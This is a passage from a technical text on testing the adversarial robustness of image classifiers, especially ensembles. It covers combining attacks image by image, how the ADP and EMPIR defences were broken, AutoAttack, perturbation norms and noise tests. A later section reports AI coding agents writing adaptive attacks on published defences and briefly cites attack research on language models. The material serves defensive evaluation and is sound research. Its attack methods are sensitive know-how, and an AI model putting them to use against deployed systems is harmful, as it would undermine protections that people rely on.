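Attacks that rely on the same information tend to fail on the same images, so a tester may learn little more from running several of them than from running one. The original tests of the ADP ensemble had this problem. A tester needs attacks that fail for different reasons, and needs to count every image on which at least one of them succeeds.

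### Attacks that fail together

The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random start. The momentum iterative method (MIM) keeps a running total of past gradients, so one unusual step does not change its course:

$$g^{t+1}=\mu g^{t}+\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\|_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})\big).$$

Setting $\mu=0$ in MIM gives BIM. BIM, PGD and MIM all follow the gradient of the same loss, and if a saturated member contributes nothing to that gradient, momentum has nothing to accumulate from it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore expect the three attacks to fail together. FGSM adds even less, since a working multi-step attack should always beat it. It is mainly useful as a warning when it finds adversarial examples that the multi-step attacks miss.

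Sorting attacks by the information they use makes such overlaps easier to see:

| What the attack relies on | Examples | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of a loss, starting near the original image | FGSM, BIM, PGD, MIM | Saturated, cancelling or jagged gradients |
| The model's scores | Square attack | Scores that barely change or vary at random |
| The model's labels | HopSkipJump, PopSkipJump | Random labels, or too few queries |
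| Another model | Transfer attacks | A substitute with different weaknesses |
| A misclassified image far from the original | Brendel–Bethge attack | A poor starting image, or bad gradients near the boundary |

The categories overlap. HopSkipJump also starts from a misclassified image. The Brendel–Bethge attack also uses gradients, but it computes them close to the decision boundary, where the two leading labels are almost tied and the model's output is far from saturated.

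### Taking ADP from 48% to 0%

ADP trains its members together on the loss

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_m(x),y)\;-\;\lambda_1 H\big(F(x)\big)\;-\;\lambda_2 V^2 .$$

$H$ is the entropy of the ensemble's prediction, which is high when the ensemble is uncertain. $V$ is the volume spanned by the members' probabilities for the wrong labels, and it grows as those probabilities become less alike. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in this loss designed to mask gradients, so they expected ordinary gradient attacks to work.

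Two of the published results for ADP looked odd. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.02, ADP scored 30.4% and an adversarially trained network scored 27.8%, but an ensemble like ADP, trained without adversarial examples, was unlikely to do better. The BIM attack also tended to beat PGD, although the two differ only in where they start.

The attacks' settings probably explain the second oddity. BIM, PGD and MIM each took ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$, which add up to exactly $\varepsilon$. BIM starts from the original image, so it can just reach the edge of the allowed range if every step points the same way. PGD may start a pixel value on the wrong side of the original, more than $\varepsilon$ from the edge it is moving towards, so it can bring only about half of the pixel values to that edge.

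Tramèr and colleagues attacked the published CIFAR-10 ensemble with the best reported result, 48.4% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.01, strengthening the attack one change at a time.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48.4% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack repeated on the surviving images | 0% |

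Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, so it had converged by then. For the images on which it still failed, Tramèr and colleagues used the Brendel–Bethge attack. They found its starting points by running PGD with a limit of 0.15, fifteen times the real one. The attack then moved along the decision boundary towards the original image for 20 steps. In the fenced field of the first section, this is like starting on high ground outside the fence and following the edge of that ground inwards, whereas PGD starts at the centre and has to find a way up.

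Better settings for PGD alone removed about 38 of the 48 points, so the main fault in the original evaluation was a poorly tuned attack. A different kind of attack mattered only for the last few images, but without it ADP would still have seemed to protect 7% of images.

Black-box tests also pointed to gradient masking in ADP, since Yang and colleagues' transfer attack lowered its accuracy more than their white-box attack did. A transfer attack needs no gradients from the ensemble, so it could have raised suspicion before anyone worked out which PGD settings were at fault.

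### A simple attack on EMPIR

EMPIR looked harder to attack because its low-precision members round their weights and internal signals, and rounding has no useful derivative. Its code already contained a standard remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). An attack using BPDA runs the real non-differentiable component to compute the prediction, but substitutes a similar, differentiable function to compute the gradient.

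The CIFAR-10 version has three members and takes a majority vote. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the members' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy of the average. This departs from their own recommendation that a higher loss should always mean a more successful attack, because one completely wrong member can raise the loss while the other two still outvote it. They tried this attack before building anything more complicated, and it reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

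Sen and colleagues had reported about 14% accuracy at a limit of 0.1, using 40 steps. Every change allowed at 0.031 is also allowed at 0.1, so EMPIR's true accuracy at the larger limit should also be no higher than about 1.5%.

### Combining results image by image

Suppose a tester runs three attacks on the same ten images, all of which the model labels correctly at first. Attack A makes the model mislabel images 1 to 4, B makes it mislabel images 3 to 6, and C makes it mislabel images 7 and 8.

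| Attacks | Images fooled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–4 | 60% |
| B | 3–6 | 60% |
| C | 7, 8 | 80% |
| A and B | 1–6 | 40% |
| A and C | 1–4, 7, 8 | 40% |
| A, B and C | 1–8 | 20% |

Reporting the best single attack gives 60%, and averaging the three gives 67%. Both figures are misleading, because the tester already has adversarial examples for eight of the ten images. The correct summary counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack:

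$$R_{\text{all}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{A}\mathbf 1\big[A\text{ fails on image }i\big]\;\le\;\min_A R_A .$$

This figure cannot rise as the tester adds attacks, and it remains an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. Attack C looks the weakest on its own, but adding it to A lowers the figure as much as adding B does, because C succeeds on some images where A fails. An attack with a low overall success rate may therefore still be worth keeping.

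The rule needs care with randomised ensembles, because if an image counts as fooled whenever any attack succeeds on any draw, each additional run gives the attacker another chance at a lucky draw. Croce and Hein's test suite AutoAttack is the best-known application of the rule, but for these defences they instead pick the attack that does best on average over five runs for each image.

### AutoAttack

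*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduces AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. Because the settings are fixed, a defence's designers cannot accidentally or deliberately weaken the attacks by choosing a poor step size.

**Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy** guards against the fault in the ADP evaluation. It starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the allowed range. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best point found.

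**Targeted Auto-PGD** guards against saturation in the cross-entropy. It aims at nine wrong labels in turn, using the difference-of-logits-ratio loss,

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)},$$

where $t$ is the target label and $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest logit. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so a model cannot weaken the attack merely by being very confident. The formula requires at least four labels.

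**FAB** (fast adaptive boundary) searches for the smallest change to the input that crosses the boundary between the correct label and a target label. It uses the gradients of the logits and sets no fixed limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change, which protects against problems specific to one loss.

**The Square attack** uses no gradients at all. It makes up to 5,000 queries and guards against models whose gradients are useless.

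Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks. It found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, and more than 10 points lower for 13. The following table gives its results for five CIFAR-10 defences, with perturbations limited to 8/255 or 0.031. X stands for defences from 2019, and Y and Z stand for defences from 2020.

| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
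|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| X | 92.8% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| Y | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Z | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The three gradient attacks agree closely on the adversarially trained network, which suggests that its gradients are useful. On the other networks, no single attack is safe to rely on. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss barely affected defence Y, which has no robustness, and FAB fooled no additional images on k-winners-take-all. Scoring image by image is valuable for defence X, where the combined result is almost two points below that of the best single attack.

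The last row also shows that four different attacks can all be too weak. The adaptive attack described earlier left an adversarially trained version of k-winners-take-all with almost no accuracy, so AutoAttack's 18.5% is probably far too high. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences.

That minimum has gaps when the defence is an ensemble. MORA reached accuracies up to 11 points lower on voting ensembles, and AutoAttack can badly overestimate the robustness of randomised ones. The Square attack is also likely to be less effective against voting. If an ensemble of eight returns only the share of votes for each label, most small changes to the input leave every score unchanged, so the attack gets little information about which changes help.

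Networks can still score well when PGD is the only attack. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that small CIFAR-10 networks trained by reinforcement learning kept 56% accuracy under PGD, compared with about 5% after ordinary training. The paper attributes this to PGD's difficulty in finding useful directions on these networks. If so, the 56% mostly reflects the attack's weakness rather than the networks' robustness. AutoAttack should be more effective, according to the paper, because its losses can work even when gradients are unreliable.

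### New attacks and new kinds of perturbation

Running PGD for longer and testing a model on rotated images support different conclusions, though a paper may list both as "additional attacks". A new attack within the same perturbation limit gives a new upper bound on the same worst-case accuracy. If it succeeds on inputs where earlier attacks failed, the earlier robustness figure was too high.

A new kind of perturbation changes the set of allowed images and therefore the quantity being measured. For example, shifting a picture by one pixel can turn a dark value at the edge of an object into a bright one, a change of perhaps 200 on the 255-point scale. People hardly notice the shift, but it is far outside an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. A classifier's results on shifted images therefore neither confirm nor refute its $L_\infty$ figure, although failing on them is a weakness that may matter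 a great deal in use.

Fog, blur and compression are not optimised against the particular model, so accuracy on such images measures performance under typical damage. Worst-case accuracy may be much lower. Random noise, a common test for ensembles, has the same limitation.

Results carry over between limits only if one set of images contains the other. Write $R^*_S$ for the worst-case accuracy when the attacker may choose any image in the set $S$. Then

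$$S\subseteq S'\quad\Rightarrow\quad R^*_{S'}\le R^*_S .$$

The usual CIFAR-10 limits of 8/255 in $L_\infty$ and 0.5 in $L_2$ each allow some changes that the other forbids. An $L_2$ change of 0.5 can alter a single value by half of its range, which exceeds the $L_\infty$ limit, while changing every value by 8/255 produces an $L_2$ change more than three times the $L_2$ limit. Some changes satisfy both limits, such as an $L_2$ change of 0.5 spread evenly over all 3,072 values, which alters each by only about 2.3/255. So it is worth checking whether adversarial examples found under one norm also obey the limit of another.

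Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, attacked 30 published networks under four norms, including $L_1$, the sum of the absolute changes. The table shows six of the CIFAR-10 networks, each tested on 1,000 images. Each figure is the lower of two results, one from AutoAttack and one from the researchers' own largest set of attacks.

| Perturbations used in training | $L_1$, limit 12 | $L_2$, limit 0.5 | $L_\infty$, limit 8/255 |
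|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, best overall under $L_\infty$ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.5% |
| $L_\infty$, ResNet-18 | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| $L_2$, ResNet-18 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| $L_1$ | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ together | 40.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| $L_0$ | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The two ResNet-18 networks make the fairest comparison because they come from the same researchers. Training with $L_2$ perturbations lowered robustness by 13 points under $L_\infty$ and raised it by 39 under $L_1$. The network in the last row ranked first when attackers could change only a limited number of pixels, but it had essentially no robustness under $L_1$ or $L_\infty$.

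Low accuracy under a norm that a network wasn't trained against is not a sign of gradient masking. The network in the first row scored below 8% under $L_1$, but strong attacks give nearly the same accuracy for it under $L_\infty$, so there is no reason to doubt the $L_\infty$ result.

A defence that claims to resist several kinds of perturbation must meet a stricter standard, because the attacker may choose whichever kind works on each image. The image-by-image rule also applies here, with at least one attack for each norm. The network trained on three norms together can therefore have a joint accuracy of at most 35.5%, and perhaps less if different norms fool different images. The $L_2$-trained ResNet-18 has a higher upper bound, 43.1%, although its training included only one norm. These networks come from different projects, so the comparison provides little evidence about joint training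 in general, but it shows that adding norms to the training does not guarantee broader robustness.

### Minimum-norm attacks and full curves

Scionis and colleagues used minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. If $d(x)$ is the size of that change, the accuracy at any limit $\varepsilon$ is the share of images with $d(x)>\varepsilon$, so one run gives the full curve of accuracy against $\varepsilon$. Results from several attacks can be combined by keeping the smallest change found for each image.

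Conclusions drawn at a single perturbation limit may not hold at others. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at a range of $L_2$ limits, 17 of them moved by at least five places.

Their method builds a set of attacks within a fixed query budget, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. They chose the attacks using 17 networks and tested the set on 13 others. With 12,000 queries per image, the set came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known curve for 12 of the 13 networks under $L_2$ and 10 under $L_\infty$. AutoAttack was still stronger at the standard $L_\infty$ limit, by 0.2 points on average.

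Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save computation. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, they reject the new model, since more queries can only lower its curve further. But the established model's curve is also only an upper bound. If that model is an ensemble with masked gradients, its true curve could lie well below the measured one, and the rule could reject a better model in its favour. Their attack set carries this risk because it contains only gradient attacks, and they acknowledge that it cannot faithfully evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients.

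### Stronger single attacks and automatic selection

Running AutoAttack often takes longer than training the model, according to Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. Their cheaper alternative, the probability margin attack, raises the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{pm}}=p_{\max}-p_y,$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability of any wrong label. It takes its two-stage procedure from margin decomposition. Xie and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier single attacks on the top-ranked networks of RobustBench. It was efficient enough for them to evaluate ImageNet networks on a million images.

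Those networks were adversarially trained single models, and the advantage may not extend to ensembles that average probabilities. In the two-member example from the discussion of saturation, $L_{\mathrm{pm}}$ equals $1-2P$, so its gradient gives the second member the same weight of nearly 600 to 1. A loss that works very well on one kind of model can therefore have the same problem that makes another kind hard to attack.

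Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automate the choice of attacks in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. Their method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack that fools the most additional images per step of computation. Suppose that, in the ten-image example, A and B each take 100 steps and C takes 20. The method adds C first because it fools one image per 10 steps, compared with one per 25 for A and B. It then adds A, which fools four more images, and finally B, which now fools only two more.

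Liu and colleagues used this falling benefit from each addition to prove that the selected set achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same candidates and number of steps. The guarantee applies to the network used for the selection, but sets selected on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks also worked well on others. On 45 leading defences from RobustBench, they matched or improved on existing attack sets in all but one case.

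The attacks such a procedure selects depend on the network it is run on. On the adversarially trained network in the AutoAttack table, targeted Auto-PGD alone came within 0.3 points of all four attacks together. Results on that network would give almost no reason to include the Square attack, which was by far the most useful on k-winners-take-all. Attacks for testing ensemble defences would have to be selected on ensembles, including some known to mask their gradients.

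### Can software design an adaptive attack?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, nearly all of which had already faced attacks described as adaptive. Many of those evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They were referring to a fixed procedure, not to a program that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it.

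Two of the researchers behind that claim, Carlini and Tramèr, later helped to build a benchmark that tests it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, collected 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An AI agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must produce adversarial examples within the usual limits. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers built an agent that worked through four steps:

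1. Run the defence on an image and obtain its output.
2. Make the whole computation differentiable.
3. Take one FGSM step to check that the gradient is useful.
4. Extend this to a multi-step attack.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the agent completed the first step on 31 of the 51 published implementations, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the last on 11. Some of the gradients it produced were useless. In one case, it wrapped a non-differentiable component in code whose "gradient" was the sum of the input pixels. When a multi-step attack failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Running it cost no more than a few dollars per defence.

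The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published in July 2025, reports considerably better results. A combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the published ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. Coding agents have improved rapidly in the more than a year since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what an agent could do now.

The benchmark counts a defence as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy to below half its clean accuracy, whether or not its published claim was false. A defence that correctly claimed 40% could therefore count as broken, while the adversarially trained network in the AutoAttack table would narrowly avoid this, with 44.0% against a threshold of 43.6%. An agent could also substantially lower an inflated figure without reaching the threshold.

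Work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that invented attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and proposes such searches as a minimum standard for testing defences. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants read the code of three defences and tailored attacks to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that, as of late 2025, expert humans still succeeded against language models where automated attacks had failed.

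The 2020 claim therefore still holds for fixed sets of attacks, which still miss weaknesses in voting and randomised ensembles. It no longer always holds for agents, which have broken published defences by writing code for each one. An adversarial example found by an agent is as conclusive as one found by a person, because anyone can run the model on it and check the size of the change. An agent's failure is much weaker evidence, because in early 2025 the agents failed most often at the first step, getting the defence's code to run in a usable form, which has no bearing on robustness. Many of the remaining attempts got stuck on components without derivatives or on gradients that gave the attack no useful direction, and ensembles can create both problems.

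Testing can also start before a model is finished. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) adapts a method from privacy research in which auditors plant test cases, called canaries, during training. The audit found systematic weaknesses that standard robustness evaluations had missed, both in defences tested only by attack and in defences with mathematical guarantees.

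## What Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise can test

Noise tests measure how often a classifier is still right after random changes to its input. They are quick to run and need only the predicted labels, so an ensemble's saturated, cancelling or missing gradients cannot distort them. Random noise is much weaker than an attack of the same size, and the usual noise levels exceed the limits set for attacks. Papers on defences nevertheless often print accuracy under noise next to accuracy under PGD, as if noise were one more attack.

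### Definitions and sizes

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the noisy image is

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x+\sigma z),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Clipping resets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves most values alone and sets the rest to black or white:

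$$x'_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p/2,\\ 1 & \text{with probability } p/2,\\ x_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Clipping makes Gaussian noise smaller than expected from $\sigma$. At a pixel that is already black or white, half of the possible noise values would push the pixel outside the allowed range, so clipping removes their effect. MNIST images consist almost entirely of such pixels, so noise with $\sigma=0.3$ has an $L_2$ length of about 8.4 before clipping and about 5.9 after. The attack library Foolbox therefore includes a version of Gaussian noise with a chosen $L_2$ length after clipping.

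Salt-and-pepper noise also comes in more than one version. By default, Foolbox changes all three colour values of a pixel together, which produces black and white specks. The function described in JuliaHub's *Salt and Pepper* treats each colour value separately, which produces coloured specks. With $p=5\%$, the second version selects at least one value in about 14% of pixels, so a noise level is hard to interpret unless researchers state which version they used.

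Neither noise fits easily within the usual $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$ changes about three quarters of the values by more than that. $\sigma$ would have to be about 2/255 to give an even chance of keeping all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image within the limit. Salt-and-pepper noise changes a mid-grey value by about 127/255, sixteen times the limit, so a single such change exceeds it. The natural measure for salt-and-pepper noise is $L_0$, the number of pixels changed.

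Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise can have similar $L_2$ lengths. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$ has a length of about 5.5, and salt-and-pepper noise on 5% of the colour values has a length of at least about 6.2. Even a few switched pixels can affect accuracy. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) switched only three pixels per image to keep accuracy roughly constant, because salt-and-pepper noise affects it so strongly.

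### A fixed level or a search for the smallest noise

A tester can apply noise at a fixed level and report the accuracy. Torchattacks, another attack library, adds Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$ by default. *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (2024) reports results at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, as well as under PGD.

Another way to test with noise is to increase it until the classifier makes a mistake, then report the size of the change. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) built their *Foolbox* library around this idea because they consider the smallest change that causes an error the most comparable measure of robustness. In an older version of Foolbox, documented in *Decision-based attacks*, the search for salt-and-pepper noise raises the share of affected pixels in 100 steps from 0 to 1, and repeats the search ten times by default.

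The search tries many random draws of noise on each image, so it is more likely to cause an error than a single draw. If 1% of draws at some noise level make a classifier mislabel a particular image, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 draws will do so. Accuracy after one draw per image is therefore not comparable with accuracy after a search, even at the same noise level.

Published figures for similar networks can differ widely, possibly for this reason. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues on impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, and found an average accuracy of 68.8% over five noise levels. Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues (2018), in *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics*, reported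 11.1% for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with salt-and-pepper noise on at most 5% of the pixels. The noise levels differed, and the networks may have too. But Srinivasan and colleagues treated the noise as a black-box attack, which suggests they searched over many draws.

Their network kept 32.9% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, so the noise looked like the stronger attack. The noise result does not refute the PGD figure, because the switched pixels exceed the $L_\infty$ limit.

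### Why random changes are weak

Within the same limit, a random change does far less damage than a chosen one. Consider a linear classifier with the score $w\cdot x$, whose $n$ weights come from a standard normal distribution. An attacker who may change each value by $\varepsilon$ should change every value in the direction that lowers the score. These changes all add up, and together they move the score by

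$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|\approx\varepsilon n\sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

If the tester instead chooses the direction of each change at random, most of the effects cancel. The score then moves up or down by a typical amount of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\varepsilon\sqrt n.$$

The ratio of the two is $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, which is about 44 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The exact ratio depends on the weights, and ranges from 1 if only one input has a nonzero weight to 55 if all the weights are equally large. Repeating the random test helps little. At a ratio of 44, the best of a million random changes would move the score only about 11% as far as the chosen one.

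### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Gaussian noise is more informative when it is much larger than the attack limit, because its error rate can then indicate how far away the nearest error is. For a linear classifier, only the part of the noise that points straight at the decision boundary matters. This part has standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. If the boundary lies at an $L_2$ distance $d$ from the image, the classifier errs on a share $\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$ of noisy copies, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Ford and colleagues write this relation as

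$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is about 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a length of about 5.5, more than 20 times that distance. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a length of about 0.17. A classifier can therefore be right on 99% of images with large random changes and still fail after a much smaller change chosen by an attacker.

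The relation also helps in choosing a noise level. If the boundary is at the common $L_2$ limit of 0.5, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ causes about three errors in ten million draws. A test with a thousand draws would almost certainly find none, so it could not distinguish this classifier from a much more robust one. With $\sigma=0.25$, the error rate would be 2.3%, which is easy to measure.

Combining models can improve accuracy under noise much more than it improves worst-case robustness. Suppose three linear members have boundaries perpendicular to one another, each 0.23 from the image. Under Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$, each member errs on 1% of noisy copies. A majority vote fails only when at least two members err, which happens on about 0.03% of copies. The vote makes about 1/34 as many errors as a single member, but its nearest error is $\sqrt2\times0.23\approx0.33$ from the image, only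 41% farther than a single member's.

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the relation on three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network erred 1% of the time and used PGD to find the nearest error they could. Most images lay close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its errors were farther from the images than predicted.

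A tester who applies the relation to only one wrong label can miss closer errors. For example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of copies of a panda photograph with noise of $\sigma=0.08$ as a miniature poodle. The relation puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted PGD attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an image with a different wrong label at 0.024.

If PGD finds errors in an ensemble only much farther from the input than the noise results predict, the gradients it follows may be misleading. The boundary may instead be curved in the defender's favour, as it is for the adversarially trained network, so the gap is a reason to try stronger attacks but doesn't prove gradient masking.

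For curved boundaries, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality bounds the distance from noisy copies to errors. If a classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of noisy copies, with $\mu$ below one half, at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This holds for every classifier, including any deterministic ensemble, but it does not bound the distance from the original image to an error, which ordinary robustness figures measure. Certificates built on Gaussian noise, covered in a later section, use related mathematics to prove robustness.

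### Random draws inside the limit

Random noise can directly test a gradient attack if the noise stays within the attack's perturbation limit. Noise within that limit that makes the classifier err is an adversarial example, so if the attack found none for the same image, the attack failed. The tester should then count the classifier as fooled on that image and look for the cause of the failure. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues listed such failures among their signs of obfuscated gradients.

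Foolbox has a ready-made version of the test, which by default draws uniform noise with a fixed $L_\infty$ size 100 times per image. Finding no errors with it is very weak evidence of robustness. Uniform noise is weaker than random changes of exactly $\pm\varepsilon$, because most of its values are well below the limit. In the linear example, the best of 100 draws would move the score only about 3% as far as the chosen change does. At a limit of 8/255, the test would therefore find an error only if an attacker could succeed by changing each value by about a quarter of one brightness level. Even 100,000 draws would raise the 3% only to about 6%.

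A positive result is therefore serious. It usually means that the gradient attack failed on images very close to the decision boundary, or on images with many misclassified inputs nearby. An attack that fails on such easy cases has probably also failed on many harder ones.

*Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) applies the 2018 checks to a new defence, and answers the item on undiscovered adversarial examples by noting that FGSM and PGD still fool the network. Random draws on the images that PGD failed to break would answer it more directly. *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* is stricter in one of its tests, counting an attack as successful whenever the gradient is zero for some pixels, because the missing gradient may have stopped the attack.

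Noise tests on randomised ensembles need a control, because a wrong label may result from the choice of member rather than from the noise. With 100 draws, even a rare mistake by one member is likely to appear. The tester should submit the unaltered image the same number of times and compare the error rates.

Noise can also expose a false gain against an attack that uses only labels. Srinivasan and colleagues added a random step that moves each image towards typical training images before classification. On CIFAR-10, this raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy under the Boundary Attack from 35.0% to 73.6%, while accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise stayed at 11.1%. Random labels can misdirect the Boundary Attack's search, as they do HopSkipJump's. The noise tests a different threat model, but the contrast suggests that much of the gain came from disrupting the search. On MNIST,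 the same step raised accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise from 41.6% to 80.7%, so it did help remove the specks there.

### High accuracy in noise

Ford and colleagues proposed testing new defences with large Gaussian noise. They tried this on several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, the removal of fine colour detail, and random resizing. None of these improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise, but training on noise did. They concluded that a noise test could have shown the designers that their methods relied on vanishing gradients.

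A defence trained on noise can easily pass this check. The next table shows how CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways performed on images with impulse noise, on images with reduced contrast, and on average over a benchmark of common image corruptions. Two of the networks were trained on images with Gaussian noise at random levels up to the stated $\sigma$.

| Training | Impulse noise | Reduced contrast | All corruptions |
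|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.3% | 92.2% | 76.3% |
| Adversarial | 68.8% | 77.0% | 80.9% |
| Gaussian noise, up to 0.1 | 81.5% | 58.9% | 81.2% |
| Gaussian noise, up to 0.4 | 84.5% | 41.5% | 74.7% |

The noise-trained networks were clearly more accurate than the adversarially trained one in impulse noise, even though they had trained on a different kind of noise. However, the adversarially trained network did better under small adversarial changes. Training on noise made the networks somewhat more robust to attacks, but it raised the level of noise they could tolerate more than it increased the distance to the nearest error. A tester who ranked these networks by their accuracy in noise would therefore have chosen one that was less robust to attacks.

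Both adversarial training and noise training made the networks worse on low-contrast images, which is a reason not to treat noise as a substitute for other kinds of damage.

Even networks trained on noisy images misclassify many noisy test images. One of Ford and colleagues' networks, trained and tested with noise of $\sigma=0.15$, reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images. By the isoperimetric inequality, many noisy test images must then be close to an input that the network misclassifies.

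How a tester stores the noisy images can also change the result. An ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise was 57% accurate on the benchmark's strongest Gaussian noise when the program added the noise in memory. It was only 10% accurate on the published copies, which had been through JPEG compression, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

A failed noise check does not prove masking either. On MNIST, Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary network with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which is robust to $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3:

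| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.3$ | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, $p=0.2$ | 81.4% | 27.5% |

Pepper noise sets the selected pixels to black only. The results were probably poor because the adversarially trained network had learned to apply a threshold to each pixel. A threshold removes changes of up to 0.3 from pixels that are nearly black or white, but larger changes can cross it. The network's robustness within the training limit was real but did not extend to noise with larger changes.

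*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) adds random noise inside a network, with a pattern based on how the network's internal signals respond to altered images. Patterns derived from Gaussian noise protected against attacks about as well as patterns derived from adversarial examples, though slightly less well against small white-box attacks. Robustness to one kind of natural image change largely did not transfer to other kinds. Noise inside the network can also disrupt the gradients that white-box attacks follow, so the attack results need the same care as those for any other randomised defence.

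### Noise and the Pointwise attack on MNIST

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, 2018) used both types of noise as simple baselines alongside much stronger attacks. Their defence, analysis by synthesis (ABS), learns a separate model of how each digit looks and chooses the digit whose model best fits the image. They compared it with four other classifiers and with a version of ABS that first turns every pixel black or white.

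They also introduced the Pointwise attack, which turns salt-and-pepper noise into a proper search:

1. Add salt-and-pepper noise until the classifier errs.
2. Go through the changed pixels one at a time and restore each to its original value if the image stays misclassified.
3. Repeat until no further pixel can return to its original value.

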